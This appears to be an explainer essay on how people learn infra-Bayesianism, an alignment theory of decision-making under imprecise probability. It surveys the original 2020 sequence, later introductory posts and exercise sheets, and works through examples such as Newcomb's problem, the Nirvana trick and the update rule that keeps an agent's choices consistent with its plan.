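# Explainers and exercise sheets for learning infra-Bayesianism and other hard alignment theories

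## Research debt, and why infra-Bayesianism is hard to learn

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. It is part of research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning represents each hypothesis about the world as one probability distribution. Infra-Bayesianism represents each hypothesis as a set of distributions, and an agent that follows the theory plans for the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel began publishing the theory in August 2020 as a sequence of long, proof-heavy posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. People who wanted to learn the theory kept giving up on these posts. Since 2021, Appel and other writers have produced introductory texts (explainers) and exercise sheets. Alignment researchers call such reworking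 of existing research distillation, which is unrelated to the distillation that trains small AI models on the output of large ones.

### Olah and Carter's argument

The best-known case for distillation is an essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter in Distill, an online journal devoted to clear and interactive explanations of research. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare learning a research field to climbing a mountain that grows taller as each generation piles stones on the top. People treat the climb as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter treat it as debt, like the technical debt that programmers run up when they write code quickly and leave the mess for later. The Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page reproduces their list of its forms:

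- Poor exposition: nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, so every reader has to struggle for it.
- Undigested ideas: the idea is still rough, and nobody has yet found the right analogies and language for it.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field gets stuck with the first formalism that someone happened to develop.
- Noise: so many badly explained papers compete for attention that readers cannot filter them. Olah and Carter think experts feel research debt mainly in this form.

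An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another, each spends roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining one's own work and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Putting more effort into explaining lowers b, which is multiplied by N. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 30 hours.

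Infra-Bayesianism has a far smaller audience than that, so an explainer is worth writing only if it saves each reader a lot of time. That is plausible for a theory that takes weeks to learn. To use invented numbers, an explainer that takes 100 hours to write and saves each reader 20 hours makes up for the writing time after five readers.

According to Olah and Carter, researchers don't distil research because they don't think it is worth taking energy away from new results. Some people do want their work to look difficult, but in Olah and Carter's experience most good researchers do not think that way. Those who would like to distil lack a career path, places to learn and role models, because colleagues do not count the work as a real research contribution. Olah and Carter see no easy solution. One textbook author cannot polish a whole field, and non-experts cannot do the job either, since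 a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

Distill was partly an attempt to supply the missing recognition, but its editors later decided that it had failed to do so. In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. The editors no longer believed that a journal changes how institutions judge unconventional publications, since liberal institutions take good articles seriously anyway and conservative ones remain unpersuaded. They now thought the bottleneck was the effort such articles take and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they require. Volunteer editors had often spent 50 or more hours improving a single early submission, and several burned out. Distill had unusually high visual standards, so these hours can't be applied directly to a text about measure theory. Still,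 its experience suggests giving more weight to effort, and less to recognition, than the 2017 diagnosis did.

The documented link between the essay and alignment writing is modest. The tag page that quotes it, last updated on 21 August 2020, collects forum posts that explain other people's research. One is *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* by adamShimi (2021), an early explainer.

### The theory in brief

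A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and adjusts its confidence in each as evidence comes in. Theorems guarantee that the learner's predictions converge on what happens if one of the hypotheses is true, but these guarantees mostly vanish if none is. The second case is called non-realizability. On AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast of interviews with alignment researchers, Kosoy explained why it is normal for an agent in the real world. The agent has to be able to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. None can therefore fully describe the world, which contains the agent and perhaps other agents just as complicated.

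Kosoy and Appel's response is to stop asking for a complete description. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and consider the hypothesis "every odd bit is 0, the even bits are unknown". No single probability distribution expresses this, because a distribution has to put some probability on bit 2. A set can. Take all the distributions that give probability 1 to the odd bits being 0, whatever they predict about the even ones. The set is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members is also a member, and it is closed under limits. Such a set is a credal set. (Kosoy used nearly this example on the podcast, and the odd and even bits trade places partway through the answer, which can cost a newcomer some minutes.)

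The agent then needs a way to choose. Under the maximin rule it works out, for each policy, the expected utility in the worst environment that the set allows, and picks the policy for which this figure is highest:

choose π to maximise min over e in B of E[U | π, e]

Here π is a policy, B the set of environments, and U the utility. A ticket that pays 1 if bit 1 is 0 guarantees the agent 1, because every distribution in the credal set gives that event probability 1. A ticket that pays 1 if bit 2 is 0 guarantees 0, because the set contains distributions in which bit 2 is certainly 1. A ticket that pays 1 if bit 2 is 1 also guarantees 0, because the set also contains distributions in which bit 2 is certainly 0. Yet the two tickets on bit 2 together always pay 1. A single distribution would value them at p and 1 − p, which add up to 1, so no single distribution reproduces the agent's valuations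 of 0 and 0.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Filan asked about averaging over the set to get back to ordinary probability. Kosoy answered that any average returns the agent to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees cover only environments that match something in the prior. In the example, an average commits the agent to definite odds on the even bits, and those odds can be badly wrong if a very complicated process generates the bits.

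The rule is less pessimistic than it sounds, because the agent holds many credal sets and puts an ordinary prior over them. If it gives half the weight to the hypothesis above and half to its counterpart, "every even bit is 0, the odd bits are unknown", the ticket on bit 2 has a value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. Under suitable conditions on the hypotheses, if the true environment lies in one of the sets, the agent eventually does at least as well as that set's worst case allows.

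### The 2020 sequence as a text to learn from

The sequence began as a distillation. Its opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Kosoy, describes a plan to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on an earlier idea into one short write-up. The earlier mathematics did not quite work. Kosoy found a more general object that did, and five months later the write-up had become a research programme. Olah and Carter wrote that explaining an idea often changes it, and that happened here, but the result was a report of new research in the order the proofs required.

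The infra-Bayesianism sequence warns that it has "the math textbook issue": readers must learn many new concepts that build on each other, and nobody can do it in one sitting. It offered a group read-through on a chat server, where its writers would answer questions. The second post assumes topology and linear algebra and teaches functional analysis along the way. It opens with a list of about thirty notation entries and advises readers to keep the list open in a second browser tab.

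The definitions build on one another roughly as follows. A credal set holds too little information for updating on evidence, so infra-Bayesianism attaches to each distribution a weight and a number that records utility from branches that did not happen. The result is an a-measure. Allowing limited negative amounts of probability gives an sa-measure, and an infradistribution is a set of these that meets further conditions. (nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* page describes infradistributions as generalising credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions.) A belief function assigns a set of such measures to each policy, and only then does the decision theory that many readers came for begin. Diffractor and Vanessa remark that the negative measures appear only in intermediate steps and can be ignored in the final results, but a first-time reader still has to get through them. Later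 posts build on this material, and "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" lists the second post as a mandatory prerequisite.

### Readers who gave up

In March 2022, the alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised a job to help make infra-Bayesianism easier to learn. Demski considered the theory very promising because it yields guarantees about the quality of decisions, while rival theories mostly bound prediction errors. But several people had told Demski that they "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and Demski was tempted to call the experience nearly universal. Demski had carefully worked through the first three posts and returned to the notes more than once, but still did not feel fluent enough to apply the concepts with confidence.

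The advertisement asked for a skilled editor with good judgement about exposition who could fully understand the mathematics (mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis). Likely tasks included re-explaining the theory from the ground up and helping with a textbook and an exercise sheet. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the notice on to a forum of category theorists on 24 March, with a message that described such frameworks as accessible to only a few people.

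The comments under the advertisement are more specific about where people stopped. One reader "read" four posts before giving up, tried again, and still could not say in words what an inframeasure is. Their best guess was a way "to put some bayes in your bayes". They had also looked for lecture videos and found none. A commenter with a background in mathematics had given up too, and added that it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Someone else wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages, pitched between the informal summaries and the full sequence. Another commenter said the AXRP interview was the first treatment that had not driven them away.

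In perhaps the most telling comment, the writer explains clearly why sets of distributions help with non-realizability, but notes in brackets that they have forgotten why one cannot simply update every distribution in the set. One of the theory's creators had to supply the reasons.

The comments cannot give a drop-out rate, because the commenters chose to respond to a post that announced a communication problem, and nobody counted the readers who got through. Demski's own case is stronger evidence, because a specialist with a strong motive went through the material several times and still could not use it. In *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022), who teach the theory, also acknowledge remarks that the posts are a formidable body of work to get through.

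### How much of the difficulty is debt

Poor exposition accounts for a good part of these complaints. A competent writer could supply the missing middle-length article and the missing statement of where the definitions lead without proving anything new. An early reader of the decision-theory post asked the authors for such a statement, along with a worked example of an update.

The notation also made the sequence harder to read. In the second post, λ stands first for the weight on a measure and later for a way of writing functions, and readers have to tell the two apart by context. The authors have since added a note to the opening post saying that the sequence's notation is obsolete.

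Undigested ideas probably mattered more than either, because they limited what any explainer could do. Appel later commented on the opening post that much of the theory could now be explained from scratch better than the sequence explains it. The example was the "Nirvana trick", which handles problems where something predicts the agent's behaviour. The agent imagines an enormous reward whenever the prediction fails, so a planner for the worst case never counts on the prediction failing. Appel had first regarded the trick as a "weird hack that happens to work", but it later turned out to follow naturally from the mathematics. Anyone explaining the theory still had no settled version to work from in 2022, when one of the creators wrote under Demski's advertisement that it was not clear which kinds of infradistribution the theory really needs, from plain credal sets up to the most general.

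Noise fits less well, since hardly anyone else was publishing on the subject. But Olah and Carter also use the term for the effort of extracting one simple sentence from a paper to decide whether to read on. The mathematician who could not tell whether the theory was worth the time had this problem.

Some difficulty remains after all this. An agent that plans for the worst case may hedge between two possible futures. If it then finds itself in one of them, updates each distribution separately and forgets the other future, it may prefer an action that its original plan ruled out. Kosoy explained on AXRP that fixing this requires a richer object than a credal set. A reader can put off learning about that object by having the agent fix its whole policy in advance, but needs it to understand the update rule. adamShimi blamed the difficulty mostly on the theory's complexity and its barely stated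 links to earlier research, and thought the authors were good at giving intuitions. The Nirvana trick is a reason for some caution about that view, because what seemed unavoidably awkward in 2020 was partly an idea that nobody had fully worked out.

Poor explanation was a common complaint about alignment research, and infra-Bayesianism was an extreme case. On 4 April 2022, within weeks of Demski's advertisement, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers*, which opens by saying that many technical alignment researchers are poor or mediocre at writing up their ideas. Wentworth included himself. One of his recent posts had appeared about two months after he finished the rough mathematics, because a decent explanation took that long. He wanted some people to distil published work independently and others to join a researcher or small team and write up its ideas as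 they developed. He expected that few candidates for the independent role would be able to invent new examples and find the intuitive story behind a proof.

Many people responded, through contests, training programmes and other channels. In a later review comment under *Call For Distillers*, a reviewer wrote that some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and that as a result they had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer noted that writing a distillation is a natural way to learn a subject, so most of the people doing it were not yet skilled at it.

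## How explainers simplify the theory, and what they lose

In January 2021, five months after the sequence began, Adam Shimi published *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* for readers who found the original too dense. Shimi left out most of the proofs and many of the results, aiming to give readers enough of an overview to explore the sequence by themselves. Shimi suggested either reading the post once quickly or spending between two hours and a whole afternoon on it. Kosoy and Appel answered Shimi's questions and gave feedback on the post.

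### Shimi's map and the finite case

Shimi begins with the assumptions behind the research. Experiments alone cannot show that an AI system is aligned, because some failures would happen at a scale where nobody could step in. The missing guarantees have to come from a mathematical theory, and the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Shimi thinks nearly all alignment researchers accept the point about experiments. They disagree about the need for a mathematical theory, because some would welcome theorems that provide these guarantees but doubt that they exist.

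Shimi next gives a map of the theory and the posts that present it. Earlier work on imprecise probability used sets of distributions, and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved, handled non-realizability. But both offer guarantees about predictions, while infra-Bayesianism aims for guarantees about expected utility. Shimi then lists the post and definition number for each object, and follows one path through the posts to problems like Newcomb's, in which something predicts the agent's choice.

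The most useful device on this path is to make everything finite. The sequence allows infinitely long histories and therefore needs functional analysis, which is roughly linear algebra in infinitely many dimensions. Shimi had trouble following that part even with twenty Wikipedia pages to hand. If histories stop at some fixed length, only finitely many outcomes remain, and a measure over k outcomes is just a list of k non-negative numbers, or a point in k-dimensional space. An a-measure has one more number, b, for the utility from branches that did not happen. If outcome i has weight m(i) and utility f(i), the value of the a-measure is

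m(1)f(1) + … + m(k)f(k) + b

and the value of a set of a-measures is the lowest value among its members. To use invented numbers, take two outcomes that pay 1 and 0. An a-measure with weights 0.3 and 0.2 and b = 0.1 has the value 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.4.

With this formula Shimi can explain the conditions on an infradistribution one by one, and most of them turn out to be bookkeeping:

- The set is not empty. (Shimi jokes that this is the most complex condition.)
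- It is closed and convex. Adding limit points does not change the lowest value, and a mixture of two members has a value between theirs.
- It is upper complete, which means that adding any sa-measure to a member gives another member. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, an sa-measure never has a negative value, so the new points are never worse than the old ones.
- Its minimal points, the ones that settle the worst case, have no negative weights. They are ordinary probability distributions with a scale factor and a constant.
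- It is normalised. If every outcome is worth 0, the set's value is 0, and if every outcome is worth 1, its value is 1.

The remaining condition keeps the minimal points inside a compact set. Shimi writes "I don't know exactly where this condition matters" and asks readers to accept it as a mathematical convenience. The admission helps readers who can't see the point of the condition, because they learn that Shimi wasn't sure either.

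A finite set of outcomes is automatically compact, and every function on it is continuous, so a reader who learns only the finite case cannot see what many of the sequence's assumptions are for. A fixed cut-off on histories also excludes the long run, which the learning guarantees are about.

### Larsen's two bits and the Nirvana trick

Thomas Larsen's May 2022 explainer assumes less mathematics than Shimi's. It starts with a world of two bits, which has four possible states. In his example, a Bayesian agent gives some probability to (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) but none to (1,1). If it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the state is (1,0), even if the state is actually (1,1). Larsen uses this to motivate sets of distributions, and then calls any convex set of them an infradistribution.

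In the sequence's terms that is only the crisp case, the credal set. One reader commented that infradistributions now felt intuitive, a bit like probabilities that are intervals. For credal sets over two outcomes this is exactly right, and on AXRP Kosoy gave the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 as an example. But the reader has not yet met the weight or the constant in an a-measure. (Larsen's two bits also trade places partway through an example, the same kind of slip as in the podcast.)

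Larsen's main interest is in decision problems, and the post is at its best on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $100 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and is empty otherwise. The agent cannot model the predictor, which is powerful enough to simulate the agent, so it considers a set of two environments, one for each prediction. Murphy, the sequence's name for an imagined adversary, then picks the worse one. Taking both boxes always adds a dollar, so plain maximin recommends two boxes. The Nirvana trick changes the payoff to infinity wherever the prediction and the action disagree:

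| Policy | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box, plain maximin | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, plain maximin | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| One box, Nirvana trick | 100 | ∞ | 100 |
| Two boxes, Nirvana trick | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Murphy never chooses an infinite payoff, so each policy meets only the correct prediction, and one box wins by 100 to 1.

On AXRP, Kosoy defended the infinite reward for a failed prediction, which looks like cheating. She argued that the agent never sees a reliable predictor fail, so nothing it observes contradicts the assumption. She also described a tidier version, in which a failed prediction leads to an empty set of possible outcomes. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the infinite payoff follows from treating a failed prediction as impossible.

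Larsen then shows where the trick fails. In this example, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to take that box alone. An agent that takes both boxes when the second is empty and only the second when it is full would actually earn $100, while one that always takes both would earn $1. Yet both policies have a worst case of $1, because Murphy can show the first agent an empty box on the false prediction that it would have taken both had the box been full. That agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong and never reaches Nirvana. If the predictor has even a small chance of making a mistake, the agent sometimes does see a full box. A mismatch between prediction and policy then has an infinite expected payoff, and the right policy again scores highest.

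Shimi's explanation of the same failure is longer and uses a formal condition called pseudocausality, which requires, roughly, that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Shimi understood the Nirvana trick only after working through the definitions of causality, and so puts it near the end. Larsen's payoff tables suggest that most readers could learn it sooner. The tables also help in checking Shimi's discussion of the perfect predictor, which has the full and empty boxes the wrong way round.

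Larsen assumes that the agent's policy is a fixed function from observations to actions but does not say how much depends on this assumption. Diffractor and Vanessa explain that the infinite-reward version of the trick fails for policies that choose at random. Such a policy always has some chance of contradicting a definite prediction, so its expected payoff would always be infinite.

### Why the agent cannot update each distribution separately

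A reader of a later explainer summed up infra-Bayesianism as keeping a convex set of distributions, discarding those the evidence rules out, and choosing by the worst of the rest. The reader suspected this was wrong but could not say why. Larsen's post does not correct this summary because it gives no update rule. Shimi does explain that updating each distribution separately loses information and makes the agent depart from its own plan. But Shimi's main illustration, a stranded hitchhiker whose driver can tell whether the hitchhiker will pay on arrival, adds the complication of a predictor. The opening post of the sequence has an example that needs only arithmetic.

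Someone flips a fair coin. The agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". Diffractor and Vanessa give it two possible environments and no probabilities for them:

- COPY pays 1 if the agent names the coin's face and 0 if it does not.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, saying "tails" pays 1 and saying "heads" pays 0.

Before the flip, always saying "tails" is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Matching the coin is worth 1 in COPY but only ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25. The other two deterministic policies do no better than that. The agent therefore plans to say "tails" every time. (If it could randomise in private, it could say "tails" three times out of four on heads and guarantee 0.625, but the sequence allows only deterministic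 policies.)

Now the coin lands heads. Heads had probability ½ in both environments, so it rules out neither. If the agent updates each environment separately, either answer yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". To recover its plan, it has to remember what the tails branch was worth. The agent would have said "tails" there, so that branch contributed ½ × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

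| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heads", separate updating | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", separate updating | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", tails branch included | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails", tails branch included | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

With the tails branch included, the agent again prefers "tails", by 0.5 to 0.25. Its choice after the evidence now agrees with its original plan. This property is called dynamic consistency, and it is the reason for using a-measures. The weight in an a-measure records how probable the environment made the observation (½ in both cases here), and the constant records the utility from the branch that did not happen. The full update also rescales the result to meet the normalisation condition, here by subtracting 0.25 from every value and dividing by 0.5, which leaves "tails"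 ahead by 0.5 to 0.

The weights start to matter when the environments give the evidence different probabilities. In another of Diffractor and Vanessa's examples, one distribution gives the observation a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.01. Updating each distribution separately discards this fifty-fold difference. Keeping the weights without the constants would be worse. With utilities between 0 and 1, the second distribution could contribute at most 0.01, so it would nearly always be the worst case, and the agent would plan for the possibility that the evidence counts against. The constants add back the utility from the branch that did not happen, which had 99% of the probability under the second distribution, so that distribution may no longer be the worst case.

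Separate updating produces only a tie in the coin example. A reader of the opening post broke the tie by changing one payoff, so that saying "heads" on heads in REVERSE HEADS has a payoff of 0.1. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan, because it guarantees 0.5 and matching the coin guarantees only 0.3. But after seeing heads, an agent that uses separate updating strictly prefers to say "heads", which guarantees 0.1 rather than 0. The reader took this as an argument for saying "heads", and asked why an agent that has seen the coin should follow the plan it chose beforehand.

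One of the theory's creators replied that the same question arises for Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, and nothing forces later beliefs to follow from earlier ones. The rule describes the later beliefs that the earlier self would enforce if it could. Learning guarantees are also defined relative to the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that prior. The second argument seems stronger because the theory is meant to provide such guarantees, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't care about them.

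The constant in the update is an amount of utility, so the updated belief depends on what the agent wants and on what it would have done if the coin had landed tails. Two infra-Bayesians with different goals may therefore end up with different beliefs even if they share a prior and see the same evidence, whereas two Bayesians would end up with the same beliefs. The simplified picture completely hides this odd consequence.

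### Gaps that readers found

In a comment under Demski's job advertisement, Kosoy explained why separate updating fails and added that the correct rule was not new, since Gilboa and Schmeidler had published it in 1993. They treat beliefs as orderings of actions and do not use a-measures, but their result is equivalent. In describing earlier work, Shimi mentions the imprecise-probability theorists Walley and Peng but not this paper. According to Kosoy, the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

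Kosoy also doubted that the theory needs a good update rule as much as it needs good learning algorithms. If Kosoy is right, Larsen's omission matters less than the coin example suggests, but it still keeps readers from seeing why the 2020 sequence defines its objects as it does.

A more serious omission in Larsen's post is that the agent holds many hypotheses and gives each a probability. A reader asked in the comments where the set of environments comes from, since an agent that allowed for every possible environment would have to behave as if it lived in the worst one. The reply explained the hypotheses and their probabilities, and described each hypothesis as a set of a-measures. This fuller definition of the theory's main object appears only in the comments.

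Another reader thought the solution to Newcomb's problem was just evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the prediction. Larsen agreed that the two coincide there, but pointed to counterfactual mugging as a case where they differ. In the version Kosoy described on AXRP, a predictor flips a fair coin and on heads asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $499,950 on average. But an evidential agent that has seen heads ignores the tails branch, as the separate updater did in the coin example, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses.

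A commenter also disputed Larsen's claim that an agent cannot contain a model of itself because this leads to an infinite regress. Compressed descriptions can include themselves, as quines (programs that print their own source code) do. This objection doesn't affect Larsen's separate argument that a world may take more computation than any hypothesis the agent can use.

Describing the worst case as an adversary called Murphy can also mislead readers. One reader of the opening post took the adversary literally and worried that a maximin agent would want to destroy resources to stop Murphy from using them. One of the theory's creators replied that Murphy is only a name for the minimum in the formula and urged the reader to work with the equations. In the equations, a hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect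 the agent's choice.

### The shorter explainers and Wentworth's bounty

Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* is for readers with high-school mathematics. It leaves out Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick. It illustrates the update rule with pictures of someone searching a dark room for a phone, who has two guesses about where it is. Kirchner introduces a parameter for how much the searcher cares about outcomes that the evidence has made unlikely. When it is zero, the update is close to applying Bayes' rule to each guess. When it is one, the guess that explained the evidence badly rises sharply, and Kirchner concludes that such updates are extremely sensitive to outliers.

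Kirchner's plot adds the constant to the curve as if it were extra probability, which seems to be a misreading. Under the maximin rule, a larger constant raises the value of a guess and makes it less likely to be the worst case, so the guess has less influence on the agent's choice.

The March 2021 AXRP interview suits people who want to know what the theory is for before seeing definitions. Kosoy explains the weight and the constant in words, and Filan sends listeners to the posts for the mathematics. Filan intended the interview as context for the sequence, not a substitute for it.

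In March 2023 John Wentworth, who had called for distillers a year earlier, announced a *$500 Bounty/Contest* for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. His best guess was that an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian that models its environment as a two-player zero-sum game. On this reading, the agent makes the "max" move, the adversary makes the "min" move, and the set of environments is convex because the adversary can randomise between its options. Wentworth complained that the existing presentations rederive a lot of game theory in needlessly abstract terms without mentioning it. He wanted as many of the main definitions and results as possible translated into game theory, and had almost no interest in the measure theory.

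Wentworth counted his own three-paragraph sketch as a submission so that nobody would be paid for an entry that added nothing to it. Other people added $980 to the prize. One commenter recalled Kosoy saying in person that the game-theoretic view basically works. Wentworth's sketch covers the maximin rule and convexity but not updating, where the coin example causes problems.

None of the entries did exactly what Wentworth had asked. In his May 2023 results post, he awarded 75% of the money, about $1,110, to David Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. He called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction whose conceptual language differed significantly from the original's. It can give readers a decent idea of what the theory does, as it did for Wentworth, but it contains no mathematics, so they have to connect that idea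 to the formal definitions on their own.

*Untangling Infrabayesianism*, by contrast, keeps the mathematics. Lorxus published this 28-page PDF of about 12,000 words in August 2023, three months after the deadline. It replaces most of the sequence's notation and ends with a dictionary between the two. Readers need topology, linear algebra and a little measure theory. One commenter, who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, could follow neither the sequence nor the PDF, and asked whether there was a better option than first learning whole fields of mathematics. Another wanted a single page on what the theory is supposed to achieve, because few people will start on 12,000 words of mathematics without knowing what they would get from it.

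## How exercise sheets teach the theory

On 1 September 2022, Appel, Jack Parker and Connall Garrod published *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* for readers who hope to develop their own proofs in infra-Bayesianism and use the theory casually on other problems. They thought the existing posts served these readers badly, because people can learn only so much by reading without applying anything.

Appel wrote the original problems, which lead the reader to invent most of the basic theory. Parker, Garrod and Thomas Larsen then added definitions, proof sketches and commentary as part of a project at SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Several other people, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova, tested the problems.

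### The fixed-point exercises

Appel's model was Scott Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018). A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. For example, if f is continuous, with f(0) above 0 and f(1) below 1, then f has a fixed point between 0 and 1. People used to ask Garrabrant what mathematics to study for agent foundations, the branch of alignment research that works on idealised reasoning and choice. One of his answers was to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. The index page, *Fixed Points*, lists three exercise sheets (about 30 problems), a discussion, and four examples of research that uses the theorems.

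Garrabrant's first suggestion was that local groups work through the problems together, so that they would do some mathematics as well as read papers. People could also work alone and post their questions and solutions, which had to go behind spoiler blocks. Participants in a summer fellowship tested the exercises and found errors. Before *Infra-Exercises* came out, Appel thought it would be best to copy this arrangement by releasing the sheets one at a time and having a group work through each.

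The fixed-point sheets can be done in any order, and none requires much more mathematics than a first course in its subject. The problems in *Infra-Exercises* build on one another and lead to a single theorem, so getting stuck early is a bigger problem there.

### From a concave function to a worst case

That result is the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures. (An inframeasure is an infradistribution without the normalisation condition.) One solver posted answers to problems 1 to 7, and they show the route. It is easiest to follow in a world with only one possible outcome. If x is the utility of that outcome, an a-measure with weight λ and constant b has the value λx + b, which is a straight line. Now take

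p(x) = min(x, 0.5x + 0.25)

At each x, p(x) is the lower of two lines, which belong to the a-measures (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.25) and cross at x = 0.5. At x = 0.2, the first line is at 0.2 and the second is at 0.35, so p(0.2) = 0.2. At x = 0.8, the first is at 0.8 and the second is at 0.65, so p(0.8) = 0.65.

Solvers meet these things in the opposite order. They start with a function that has certain properties, and the a-measures appear at the end.

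Problem 1 is about affine functions, which preserve mixtures: f(qx + (1 − q)y) = q f(x) + (1 − q) f(y) for any q between 0 and 1. The solver shows that f(x) − f(0) is linear, so an affine function is a linear function plus a constant.

In problem 2 the function is continuous and concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The solver shows that such a function is the lower envelope of all the affine functions above it. The region under the graph is convex, so for any point just above the graph, some straight line passes through the point without entering the region. For p and the point (0.2, 0.21), y = x + 0.01 is such a line. As the chosen point moves down towards the graph, the values of these lines at x = 0.2 get arbitrarily close to p(0.2).

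Problem 3 adds three more conditions on the function, and each restricts the lines that can lie above it:

| Condition on p | Restriction on each line λx + b | Meaning for the a-measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p never falls as x rises | λ is at least 0 | No negative weight |
| p never changes faster than x does | λ is at most 1 | Total weight of at most 1 |
| p(0) is at least 0 | b is at least 0 | No negative constant |

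The first two restrictions depend on letting x range over the whole number line. A line with slope 1.5 may lie above p near 0, but it drops below p far enough to the left. The second half of the problem covers the converse, that if every line has these properties, their lower envelope has them too and is also concave.

From problem 4 on, p takes a function f, which gives each outcome a utility, instead of the single number x. Problem 5 introduces measures, which turn such a function into a number. The simplest example is to evaluate f at one point. Another is to evaluate it at several points and add the results. In general, a measure gives each part of the space a weight, and the result is the integral of f with those weights. If raising f never lowers the result, none of the weights is negative.

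In Problem 6, an affine functional that meets the first and third conditions in the table has a linear part, which is a measure, and a constant of at least 0, so it is an a-measure. The 2020 sequence introduces a-measures by definition, so the reader has to trust that the extra number will be useful. In the exercises, an a-measure is just the form that an affine function of utilities takes. The last step combines this with the lower envelope to show that the original functional gives each f its lowest value over a set of a-measures. The solver's reaction was "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

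The argument is neat, but its worst-case conclusion comes mostly from assuming concavity. A convex function is the *upper* envelope of the affine functions below it, so the same argument with convexity would lead to best-case choice. Concavity means that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the average of their separate values. For example, each of the tickets on the unknown bit 2 is worth 0 to the agent on its own, but half of each pays 0.5 for certain. The theorem will not persuade someone to plan for the worst case if they see no reason to value bets this way.

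### Recovering the set from the function

The theorem also lets a reader move between sets and functions, which is probably the most useful skill the exercises teach. Suppose someone gives the reader p but hides the two a-measures. A line with slope λ lies on or above p if its constant is at least p(x) − λx for every x. The smallest constant that works is therefore

b(λ) = max over x of [p(x) − λx]

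For λ = 1 this is 0, and for λ = 0.5 it is 0.25, which gives the two original a-measures. For λ = 0.75 the maximum is at x = 0.5, where p(x) − λx = 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125. The point (0.75, 0.125) is an equal mixture of the two originals. For any slope λ between 0.5 and 1, b(λ) = 0.5 − 0.5λ, so the points (λ, b(λ)) form the line segment between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.25). The recovered set consists of this segment and every point that has the same slope λ as a point on the segment but a larger constant.

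To recover p from the set, the reader takes the lowest value in the set at each x. At x = 0.8, a point on the segment has the value 0.8λ + 0.5 − 0.5λ = 0.5 + 0.3λ, which is lowest at λ = 0.5 and gives 0.65. At x = 0.2, the value is 0.5 − 0.3λ, which is lowest at λ = 1 and gives 0.2. Both results match p.

The function survives the round trip unchanged, but the set has grown from two points to infinitely many. These are the harmless extra points from Shimi's explainer, which never lower the minimum. Requiring a set to be closed, convex and upper complete means including all of them from the start, so that each function corresponds to exactly one set. (If utilities only run from 0 to 1, still more points are harmless. The line 2x, for instance, never goes below p on that range.)

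The example also illustrates normalisation. Since p(0) = 0 but p(1) = 0.75 rather than 1, p is an inframeasure but not an infradistribution. Dividing p by 0.75 would make it an infradistribution.

This correspondence is a form of Legendre–Fenchel duality. It is useful because some operations are much simpler on one side. For example, to combine several hypotheses under a prior, the agent averages their functions, weighted by the prior. With sets, the agent has to pick a member from each, mix them, and repeat this for every possible choice.

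### What happened when people tried it

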